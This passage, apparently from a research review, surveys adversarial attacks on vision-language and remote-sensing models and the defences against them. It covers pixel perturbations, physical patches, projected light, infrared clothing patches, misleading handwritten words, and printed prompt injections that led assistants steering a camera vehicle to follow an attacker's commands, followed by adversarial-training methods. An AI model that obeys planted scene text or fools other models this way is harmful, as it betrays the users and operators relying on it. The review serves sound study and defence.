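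Optimizing the pattern made little difference against assistants. The average accuracy of six assistants in naming the scene fell from 25.4% to 18.1% with the optimized pattern and to 18.0% with the simulated turbulence. In a separate comparison, the turbulence altered the pixels about two and a half times as much on average, so the optimized pattern had a similar effect while changing the image less. Qwen2.5-VL's score for reporting signs of heat improved under attack, from 86.6% to 94.4%. Su and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the pattern for real thermal evidence. All four unoptimized disturbances also raised the score to about 94%, so the effect is not specific to the attack.

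The infrared results also depend on how Su and colleagues chose their images. The team drew on general collections of captioned overhead pictures and identified infrared ones by words in the file names or metadata, so any colour pictures mislabelled as infrared would have ended up in the test.

### Comparing images from two dates

A semantic change detector compares two images of the same place and reports where the land has changed and what it changed from and to, such as from field to building. Yu and colleagues ran ten-step white-box PGD at 2/255 against six such detectors, all built for this task and none a foundation model.

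The attack cut the change detectors' scores from 61.5–76.0% to 8.0–11.3% on a measure that requires both the location and the type of change to be right. The score for location alone fell much less, from 71–81% to 52–61%, so an analyst could receive a plausible map of changed areas with the wrong labels. When Yu and colleagues aimed the attack at location instead, the location score lost 70–86% of its value, which is closer to what someone hiding construction work would want.

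The most realistic attack alters only the later image, because the earlier one is usually in an archive before anyone has a reason to tamper with it. This attack removed 53% to 70% of the combined score. It also removed 25% to 58% of the score for the earlier date, although that image was untouched, because the detectors mix features from both dates. Shifting the two images by up to one pixel, a common alignment error, reduced scores by only 1% to 3%.

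These attacks transferred poorly between detectors. Image pairs altered to fool one detector lowered another's score by an average of 4.4%. The exception was the two detectors with the same type of encoder, whose scores fell by 12.8% in one direction and 26.6% in the other. Such transfer could become more common if more change detectors are built on a few public foundation models, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

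### Do specialized models resist attack better?

Training on overhead images has had no consistent effect on resistance to attack. In Fu and colleagues' captioning test, GeoThreat succeeded 72.6% of the time on the two specialized assistants, 81.9% on the three open general ones and 60.3% on GPT-5-mini. But the specialized assistants were more vulnerable in the group's classification test, where the assistants chose a scene category from a list.

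The infrared test by Su and colleagues gave similarly mixed results. The specialized assistants GeoChat and H2RSVLM lost 20% and 16% of their scene accuracy, while the general assistants lost 24% to 38%. Among encoders of the same size, however, the attack changed more of the predictions of RemoteCLIP (50.6%) and GeoRSCLIP (51.7%) than of OpenCLIP, a general model (47.9%). Artificial clouds affected GeoRSCLIP the most of the five encoders and RemoteCLIP the least.

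REOBench compares satellite and aerial image models only with one another, so it cannot show whether they are more robust than general models. The results may be mixed partly because specialized assistants get much of their visual ability from general encoders. Further training on satellite images can improve their answers without removing the weaknesses that an attack on a public CLIP model exploits.

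### Untested defences and missing sensors

None of these five studies tested a defence. According to Fu and colleagues, earlier researchers had tried several on single-task models, including adversarial training for scene classifiers, diffusion models that clean the image, and a method that restores the part of a drone picture hidden by an adversarial patch. It is unknown whether any of them would protect RemoteCLIP or GeoChat against an adaptive attack.

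Han and colleagues propose that retrieval systems look up texts for several versions of the same picture, such as a resized one and a slightly blurred one, and raise an alarm if the results disagree. In their own tests, blurring an unattacked picture changed the top five texts for more than 99% of queries, so the check could produce many false alarms unless the blur were much milder. The artificial clouds kept most of their effect after resizing and blurring.

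The tests also cover few of the sensors in use. Li and colleagues left out multispectral, hyperspectral and radar images in 2025, even though SatMAE was designed for multispectral input. The attack studies of 2026 used optical images or single-channel infrared. Fu and colleagues cite attacks on radar and hyperspectral images, but those attacks targeted single-task classifiers. Results from colour images may not carry over to radar, where a pixel's brightness depends on how the surface scatters radio waves.

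No one in these studies placed an object or pattern on the ground and photographed it from an aircraft or satellite. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on building-change detectors that used patches designed for physical use, but again the targets were not foundation models. None of the attacks had to work over several passes with different light and viewing angles, as a decoy or camouflage at a regularly watched site would have to.

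## Tests with physical objects, light and printed text

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker edited the image file directly. An attacker who can change only the physical scene has to print, wear or project a pattern, and the model receives whatever a camera records of it.

### What a camera does to a pattern

A patch covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view records a patch 24 cm wide as about 80 pixels at 5 metres, but only 8 pixels at 50 metres. If the software then shrinks the picture to 336 pixels across, the input size for LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the distant patch is little more than one pixel wide. Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. Sun and shade change its brightness, and printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Motion blur mixes neighbouring pixels,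 and compression discards fine detail.

A perturbation of 4/255 is so faint that these changes can easily destroy it. Most physical attacks therefore use strong, visible patterns in a limited area, and the usual pixel budget does not apply.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, includes the changes in the search for the pattern. The attacker looks for

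min over θ of E over x and t of L( f( t( R(x, θ) ) ) ),

where θ describes the pattern, R places it in image x, t is a randomly drawn change in viewing conditions, f is the model, and L is low when the attack succeeds. At each step the attacker draws several changes, applies them, and adjusts the pattern to improve the average result.

For example, suppose changing the label requires a shift of 2.5 in the model's score. Pattern A shifts the score by 6 from straight ahead but by 0 from the left and right, an average of 2. Pattern B shifts it by 3 from each direction. An ordinary attack on the frontal view would select A, while EOT would select B, which changes the label from all three. But a good average doesn't guarantee success in every view, and EOT covers only the changes that the attacker thought to include.

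Liang and colleagues used EOT for their patches against Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%, though moving from sun into shade can change brightness by far more. They also penalized unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, but they never printed the patches. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), which describes a patch attack on BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, also relies mainly on digital tests.

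### Coloured light and heat

An attacker can project light onto an object without touching it. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) projected a triangle using a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. Nine numbers set the triangle's position, size, colour and corners. A genetic algorithm starts with 50 random triangles, keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label, and recombines them for up to 200 generations.

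They first drew half-transparent triangles digitally on 300 COCO photographs. Each triangle could cover at most about 5% of a square picture. Accuracy fell from 93% to 11% for OpenAI's CLIP, and from 97–98% to 23–36% for three other CLIP-style models.

For the physical test, the researchers filmed household objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. They ran the search on frames from a clean video, cut the triangle to match, and filmed again with the light on. They report the share of misclassified frames for selected examples, but no distances and no success rate over all the objects they tried. Frames from one short video are nearly identical, so a high share within one video counts as little more than a single success. OpenAI's CLIP, the most vulnerable model in the digital test, was among the less affected models in the videos.

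Infrared cameras record heat, so a printed pattern that is obvious to the eye may not appear in the image. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing patch made of smooth curved lines, because fine patterns tend to disappear in thermal images. Three of the paper's eleven authors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. The paper's version of EOT varies scale, angle, contrast and sensor noise, and also bends the patch to imitate folds in cloth. The search for an effective patch requires the encoder's embeddings but not its weights. They report that the patch remained effective in infrared video of real scenes, though some defences and filming conditions reduced its effect.

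*InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates, but on an easier test. A grey patch covering about 5% of the picture made ten infrared models report a giraffe in 86% to 100% of cases. The team computed a separate patch for each image with full access to the model, and the 300 images were colour photographs that software had converted to look infrared. Nobody made the patches from a material with the right thermal properties. Four researchers worked on all three of these light and heat projects, so no independent team has yet confirmed the results.

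### Driving assistants and road signs

In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Dolphins, a driving assistant, on a real vehicle with the instruction "go straight". The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs under attack and in none of ten runs without it. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but with only ten runs, the true rate under attack could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The team added noise digitally to the camera's images before Dolphins processed them, so a real attacker would have needed access to the vehicle's electronics.

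Other teams have printed their attacks. *PhysPatch* (2025) used EOT to make patches against driving assistants, photographed the printed patches with a phone, and illustrated the results for four of its ten scenes. Such examples show that an attack can work, but not how often it does.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on a real speed-limit sign with two printed bars stuck over about 19% of it. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary image classifiers recognized it in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 when a vision-language model guided their training. But the 16 cases come from only four photographs, and the researchers did not design the bars to fool the retrained classifiers, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

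### Altitude and object size

In drone images, a patch can quickly lose its effect with distance. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EVD4UAV*, used a small drone to photograph vehicles from directly above at 50, 70 and 90 metres, giving 6,284 images with 90,886 labelled vehicles. They trained a patch against each of three conventional detectors, none of them a foundation model, and pasted it digitally onto the vehicles' roofs. The patch was 50 pixels wide at 50 metres, 40 at 70 metres and 30 at 90 metres. The table gives average precision under attack in per cent, with clean-image results in brackets. A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

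| Detector | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.5 (95.0) | 29.0 (94.7) | 51.1 (95.7) |
| DETR | 50.7 (95.2) | 73.9 (93.1) | 87.5 (91.5) |
| YOLOv8 | 33.7 (98.2) | 10.0 (98.9) | 74.5 (99.1) |

All three patches were weakest at 90 metres. Plain covers lowered precision by at most 5.3 points, so the patterns caused most of the loss in precision. When the team reduced the YOLOv8 patch from 30 to 20 pixels at 90 metres, precision recovered to 98.6%.

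A patch's effect depends on altitude as well as its size in pixels. With a 30-pixel patch, YOLOv8's precision was 84.2% at 50 metres but only 39.9% at 70, perhaps because a patch with the same number of pixels covers more of a vehicle that looks smaller. An attacker can compensate for altitude with a larger pattern, but only up to the size of the vehicle's roof.

Sun and colleagues also used CLIP, a public encoder, to design a patch that makes vehicles resemble boats. The patch did not transfer well to the detectors, whose precision, averaged over the three altitudes, remained between 87% and 92%.

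### Words that override the object

Attacks that use written words need no optimization, and a camera can capture the words legibly from many positions. In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects, and CLIP classified the objects as whatever the labels named, as *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts. Later research traced the effect of this typographic attack to particular attention heads in the encoder's later layers. These heads pass information about text to the class token.

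Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SCAM* using 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. For comparison, the team digitally covered the word with the colour of the note. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
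|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note, and CLIP chose the word about twice as often as the object. Across 99 encoders, scores fell by an average of 26 points. Encoders with the same architecture scored between 68% and 92% depending on their training data. The two LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder, so the larger language model probably accounts for much of the difference between them.

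Text can still mislead newer assistants when the visual evidence is subtle. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), researchers digitally added short texts to pictures and asked models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, whether the pictures were real or fake. Labels and instructions caused more errors than random words. An assistant has much less visual evidence for judging whether a photograph is genuine than for telling a clock from a taxi.

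### Printed instructions

Text in a scene can also act as an instruction to the model. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, put printed instructions on bags, books, posters and screens in front of a small camera vehicle that an assistant was navigating. The attacker knew the assistant's name, "Nova", but not the user's request. The table gives success rates in per cent, by distance and by viewing angle.

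| Assistant | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 82 | 36 | 69 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 77 | 21 | 78 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 89 | 28 | 70 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 81 | 50 | 5 | 53 | 3 |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewpoint, but at 60 degrees it usually failed. They counted a success whenever the answer contained the target word, so an assistant that mentioned the instruction but refused to follow it would also count as fooled. GPT-4o almost always ignored a wrong label, but when it was shown a printed command at 1 metre, its answer contained the attacker's word 93% of the time. Even allowing for how successes were counted, resistance to misleading labels is therefore poor evidence of resistance to printed commands. These assistants date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

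### Does better reading help?

A model must be able to read a sign's text to follow it. In simulated scenes, the same attack succeeded 16% to 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku and usually more than 70% of the time on other assistants. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to Haiku's weaker reading. Ten volunteers also found the text hard to read at 5 metres, rating its legibility 2 out of 5. If future models read small or slanted text better, the same sign will work from farther away.

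Processing written text can also make a model worse at other visual tasks. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports that when the internal signal that carries written text was removed from several assistants, one of them improved at counting objects by up to 6.9 points. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) cites work on "dyslexic" versions of CLIP, in which researchers disabled text-reading components. This increased resistance to typographic attacks by up to 19.6% and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. Disabling these components would suit a system that never needs to read, but not one that has to recognize road signs or vehicle markings.

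A model that recognizes words as words can treat them as separate from the object. In Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, larger language models improved both text understanding and resistance to misleading notes. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that instructing an image encoder to ignore text also made it more robust. Robustness seems to depend on whether the model can work out where the text came from and whether to trust it.

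Current models may miss some of the visual clues that text is forged. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading ≠ Seeing* that 15 models read text almost perfectly but recognized font styles poorly. A model could therefore read the words of a forged official marking correctly but miss the wrong typeface that might make a person distrust it.

### Short ranges and little inspection

Most of the physical tests took place within 5 metres. Even against conventional pedestrian detectors, the printed 24 cm patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch would have to be 8 metres wide to look as large at 50 metres as it does at 1.5 metres. A zoom lens would reduce the required width, but it would also give the defender a better view of the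 patch. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports success rates of 78% at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres for patterns that cover a vehicle, but these tests were apparently simulated.

The conditions also favoured the attackers. Zhao and colleagues fitted their light to a still object and a fixed camera, and the test with patches on the speed-limit sign had no second sensor. But an attacker may need the right conditions for only a moment. Ling and colleagues point out that as a vehicle drives toward a printed instruction, the text grows larger in the camera's view until the model can read it.

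Few of these studies included anyone who checked the scene for tampering. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) considered a gatekeeper who would notice the same word in many pictures. They avoided repetition by matching a different word to each picture, which raised attack success on CLIP by 21% compared with choosing words at random. But their attacks were digital, and they did not test whether a person would notice the added words.

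## Adversarial training of image-text encoders and assistants

Developers can try to make an encoder resist small pixel changes by training it on attacked images. Systems built on an encoder share its weakness to these changes, so a more resistant encoder could protect all of them. Some researchers briefly fine-tune the finished CLIP encoder on attacked images, while others use attacked images throughout its original training.

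### Three training losses

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet. PGD looks for the perturbation that makes an image match its label text worst, and training then adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked image matches its label again. In the notation of Schlarmann and colleagues, the loss for image x with label y is

L_TeCoA = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [ exp(s_y(x + δ)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ(x + δ)) ],

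where sₖ is the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the text for category k.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two drawbacks of this loss. It uses only the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so training can distort how images relate to any other text. It also depends only on the direction of the embedding. If fine-tuning doubled an embedding's length, the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's conversion matrix would give the language model a vector twice as long as those it was trained on.

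Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. It compares the attacked image's embedding with the clean image's embedding in the original CLIP, φ₀:

L_FARE = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖².

Because δ can be zero, a low loss also keeps the clean embedding close to the original. An existing assistant can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that a small shift in the embedding also limits the change in its similarity to any text. They stated the result for clean images, but the same argument covers attacked ones. If v is the embedding of any text, then

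|cos(φ(x + δ), v) − cos(φ₀(x), v)| ≤ 2‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖.

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and attacks can move it by at most 0.2, each similarity changes by at most 0.04. A category that leads by more than 0.08 then stays ahead. This is not a guarantee in practice, because PGD may miss the perturbation that causes the largest shift.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start. It minimizes CLIP's usual contrastive loss on the worst perturbations that PGD can find:

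min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L_con(x + δ, t) ],

where t stands for the captions. The attack tries to make each image match the wrong caption in the batch. The text encoder had learned from clean data beforehand and stayed fixed. The images came from DataComp-1B, a public web collection, and Wang and colleagues mixed the original captions with machine-written ones in equal parts. They also trained the model to write captions, which had improved both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments.

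### ImageNet accuracy under attack

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, measured by Wang and colleagues. On 1,000 images, they ran the same two 100-step Auto-PGD attacks that had reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy to zero. The number after TeCoA or FARE is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | Size and input width | Images seen in adversarial training | No attack | 4/255 |
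|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | ViT-L, 336 pixels | None | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | ViT-L, 224 pixels | 2.6 million | 74.9 | 42.5 |
| FARE-4 | ViT-L, 224 pixels | 2.6 million | 70.8 | 35.4 |
| ΔCLIP-H | ViT-H, 336 pixels | 5.8 billion | 74.8 | 60.0 |

ΔCLIP's lead does not show that its loss function is better, because the model has about twice as many parameters as the other two, takes larger images, and processed more than 2,000 times as many during adversarial training. In the last stage of training, Wang and colleagues also raised the perturbation limit to 8/255, twice the limit in this test.

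ImageNet is also an easy test for TeCoA and FARE, because both were trained on it. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models, accuracy under the same attack was 8.5% for TeCoA-4, 12.7% for FARE-4 and 88.0% for ΔCLIP.

### Losses on hard images and retrieval

Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP much worse on other images, even without an attack. The next table gives more of Wang and colleagues' results in per cent, with accuracy under 4/255 attacks in brackets. ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual positions, and EuroSAT contains satellite images of land use. In the retrieval tests, the model had to find the COCO image for a caption or the caption for an image. OpenCLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers trained on public web data without adversarial training.

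| Encoder | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | EuroSAT | Finding the image | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 77.5 (0) | 71.7 (0) | 61.4 (0) | 37.1 | 58.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 46.5 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 43.0 | 59.7 |
| TeCoA-4 | 19.8 (3.0) | 39.6 (13.1) | 22.5 (6.5) | 27.8 | 32.9 |
| FARE-4 | 23.7 (2.6) | 43.9 (9.7) | 18.2 (11.1) | 34.2 | 45.9 |
| ΔCLIP-H | 46.1 (21.6) | 63.3 (42.9) | 37.8 (5.0) | 49.2 | 68.4 |

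TeCoA-4's accuracy fell by less than two points on ImageNet but by nearly 58 on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP scored far below OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet-A but matched OpenCLIP, so the gap may come more from OpenAI's private training data than from adversarial training. ΔCLIP was better than ordinary CLIP at retrieval, though its size and the machine-written captions in its training data probably helped.

All three robust encoders did poorly on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten categories. Under attack, FARE-4 scored about 10%, which is what guessing would achieve, and the other two scored less. ΔCLIP's robustness on web photographs therefore did not carry over to these images. Even without an attack, it was 24 points less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP.

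*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an April 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues, tested six robust versions of CLIP, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. They scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached. Ordinary CLIP did better on both, but it is not a robust baseline either. It correctly classified only 38.3% of the audit's artificial pictures, generated from prompts that a genetic algorithm had evolved to cause errors, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

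Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can increase vulnerability to natural variation. The ImageNet-A results from Wang and colleagues support this for TeCoA and FARE. The RTA-100 result is harder to interpret, because a low score could mean that the words in the image misled the encoder or that it no longer recognized the object. The conclusion may not extend to encoders trained from the start on adversarially perturbed web data, since the audit's robust models were all fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

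### Fine-tuning with richer text

Three papers from 2026 try to reduce these losses by giving the encoder more varied text during fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on datasets not used for fine-tuning. The last column gives the best result for an older method under the same attack.

| Method | Training data | Training budget | Attack | No attack | Attacked | Best older method |
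|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT (February) | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 28.9 (TGA-ZSR) |
| AdvFLYP (April) | 1 million web pairs | 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 55.8 | 37.7 | 33.9 (PMG-AFT) |
| DAFT (July) | COCO | 4/255 | Two Auto-PGD attacks, 4/255 | 57.4 | 23.0 | 21.6 (FARE) |

The rows are not comparable with one another, because the datasets differ and DAFT uses a larger encoder and a stronger attack.

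SAFT comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. They attacked images from six animal categories to lower their similarity to a simple phrase, "A photo of a" followed by the label. This succeeded for every image, but when they compared the images with detailed descriptions written by a language model, similarity fell for only 64.8%. SAFT therefore attacks the average similarity to several descriptions:

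L_SAFT = −(1/K) Σₖ cos(f(x + δ), g(tₖ)),

where f and g are the image and text encoders and t₁ to t_K are descriptions of the correct category. The attack raises this loss and training lowers it. To discard false descriptions, the method keeps the five that CLIP's text encoder places closest to the category's name.

SAFT beat TGA-ZSR, the earlier method it builds on, by 3.9 points under 100-step PGD but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results also look too high. On Tiny-ImageNet, TGA-ZSR scored 47.9% under PGD and 49.0% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

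Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and measured 37.9% accuracy under ten steps of PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. Adversarial images existed for nearly every picture, but PGD failed to find many of them. Zhang and colleagues had trained TGA-ZSR on different data, so this does not prove that their version or SAFT would also fail under AutoAttack. But SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss by default, so it should be tested with an independent attack before anyone relies on its score.

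Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes a pretrained CLIP encoder with the same kind of loss as ΔCLIP. It uses one million web images with their original texts instead of labelled ImageNet photographs. The full version adds two terms to the loss. One limits changes in the image embedding, which mainly preserves accuracy on clean images. The other limits changes in the predicted match between images and texts, which mainly improves accuracy under attack.

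The web data seem to matter more than the contrastive loss. When Xing and colleagues used a contrastive loss with ImageNet labels, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's 32.2%. With web pairs and without either extra term, accuracy was 34.9%. Writing captions for the ImageNet photographs also helped, but less than using web data. On ImageNet itself, AdvFLYP reached 31.2% under ten steps of PGD, compared with 39.4% for PMG-AFT, which was trained on ImageNet. On four related datasets with different kinds of pictures, AdvFLYP led by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

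DAFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combines FARE's loss with captions:

L_DAFT = max( cos(z, n) − cos(z, p) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖z − φ₀(x)‖²,

where z is the attacked image's embedding, p the embedding of its correct caption, and n that of the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The first term is zero once the correct caption leads by at least 0.2. The choice of wrong caption is essential. When the researchers used the least similar one instead, accuracy at 2/255 fell from 38.9% to 0.2%, presumably because the correct caption already led by enough and the encoder had little left to learn.

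Most of DAFT's robustness comes from the term it shares with FARE. Under attacks of size 2/255, that term alone gave 37.7% accuracy and the caption term alone gave 33.7%. The researchers retrained FARE on COCO to make the comparison fair. DAFT's improvement over FARE is small, and it provides little evidence of how DAFT compares with large-scale training on attacked web data.

### After the language model is attached

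In Wang and colleagues' tests, most of the encoder's robustness survived in the complete assistant, even though an attacker can compute the perturbation through the language model as well as the encoder. The table gives the share of each clean score that remained at 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | LLaVA, COCO captions | LLaVA, VQA v2 | LLaVA, reading text (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
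| FARE-4 | 50% | 49% | 46% | 39% |
| ΔCLIP-H | 80% | 83% | 80% | 70% |

Each test of LLaVA used 500 images and the staged attack that had cut the ordinary version's VQA v2 accuracy to 0.3%. The share of performance that remained under attack was about the same for captions and general questions as for ImageNet. It was smaller for questions that require reading text in the image, with both encoders.

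Without an attack, LLaVA answered 76.6% of VQA v2 questions correctly with ordinary CLIP, 75.9% with ΔCLIP and 67.8% with FARE-4. FARE also increased hallucination. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present in an image, LLaVA scored 85.9 with ordinary CLIP, 84.8 with ΔCLIP and 77.8 with FARE-4. FARE-4's lower input resolution may explain some of its losses.

For a second layer of defence, Wang and colleagues attacked the images during LLaVA's instruction tuning. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the correct answer least likely, and training makes that answer likely again:

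min over φ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −Σₜ log p_φ(yₜ | x + δ, earlier words) ],

where yₜ is the t-th word of the answer and φ now stands for the assistant's weights. They call the result Δ²LLaVA. With a training budget of 4/255, it raised VQA v2 accuracy at 4/255 from 59.6% to 64.9%, while clean accuracy fell by one point.

This step works only if the encoder is already robust. When Wang and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, the model collapsed. Malik and colleagues got a similar result in June 2026. Their model's caption score on clean images, averaged over two datasets, fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores under attack still dropped to about zero.

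Malik and colleagues also compared robust encoders inside LLaVA. Several came from the AdvXL project, including AdvXLCLIP-L, which was the same size as CLIP ViT-L and had been trained on attacked web images with captions. The team retrained FARE at 336 pixels to remove its disadvantage in resolution. The table gives average scores at 8/255, twice the usual training budget of 4/255, under the two attacks the team ran on ordinary LLaVA. One is a single run of Auto-PGD against one correct answer, and the other is the stronger staged attack that cut ordinary LLaVA's accuracy to zero.

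| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack | Captions, staged attack | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, staged attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G, web data followed by ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
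| AdvXLCLIP-L, web data only | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

These results help separate the effects that ΔCLIP's comparison mixes together. AdvXLCLIP-L was no larger than the FARE encoder, yet its caption score under the staged attack was three times as high. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H scored only about four points higher than AdvXLCLIP-L on COCO captions (57.2 compared with 53.1). Large-scale adversarial training on image-text pairs therefore seems to matter more than model size. AdvXL-G, which had further adversarial training on ImageNet, was larger than AdvXLCLIP-L but scored lower, so the further training seems to undo some of the benefit.

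FARE's caption score was two thirds lower under the staged attack than under the single attack, and AdvXLCLIP-L's was about a third lower. Testing with the single attack alone would have overstated the protection both encoders provide, especially FARE.

Adversarial instruction tuning added 4.3 points on questions but only 1.9 on captions, which is a small gain for a test with 500 images per dataset. Malik and colleagues got the best results with the encoder's weights fixed. When they also trained the encoder at this stage, the caption score under the staged attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues updated the encoder at a twentieth of the usual learning rate. Their models might have done better with it fixed, though they used a different encoder.

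### Larger budgets and other kinds of attack

Robustness declines quickly when attacks exceed the training budget. AdvFLYP, trained at 1/255, had 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. Training with a larger budget helps against stronger attacks. Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255 answered 52.4% of VQA v2 questions correctly under attack at 8/255, compared with 43.9% for the version trained at 4/255. But its clean accuracy was about four points lower, and it also did worse under attack at 4/255.

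Schlarmann and colleagues wrote that third parties could no longer secretly attack users of assistants once FARE replaced the original encoder. Later evidence largely supports this at a perturbation budget of 4/255 for attacks that try to produce a chosen message. Wang and colleagues made sixty such attempts, which all succeeded against ordinary LLaVA and all failed with TeCoA-4, FARE-4 and ΔCLIP. But attacks at the same budget still cut the caption score with FARE by about half, so an attacker who only wants to hide something could still succeed.

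At 16/255, the usual budget for transfer attacks on commercial assistants, Wang and colleagues' attack produced the chosen message in 39 of 60 attempts against FARE-4 and 33 of 60 against ΔCLIP without the second layer. Δ²LLaVA reduced this to 12 when trained at 4/255 and 2 when trained at 8/255. The last figure overstates the model's safety, because its caption score in the same test fell from 107.8 to 37.0 as the attack budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. The attack usually failed to insert its message but still ruined much of the description.

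Some of the perturbations that Wang and colleagues computed at 16/255 contained recognizable pieces of the target text, although the attack was not designed to produce letters. A robust model seems to ignore many faint patterns that affect ordinary CLIP, so the attack instead produces content that the model treats as meaningful. This makes tampering easier for a person to see, but it also suggests that written words are still effective at misleading the model. Wang and colleagues propose training on images with misleading text as a further defence.

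Malik and colleagues tested their model with two other search methods and got results similar to those with Auto-PGD. These methods also made small changes across the image, so the results do not show that the model resists a printed patch, projected light or a misleading sign, which are not limited by a pixel budget. There is no direct reason to expect the training losses in this section to protect against such attacks.

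### What the training costs

To produce FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The two passes cover 0.02% as many images as CLIP's training did, but each image takes about eleven times the usual computation because ten steps of PGD are added to the weight update. Xing and colleagues ran their experiments on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor, and the DAFT team used two for each model.

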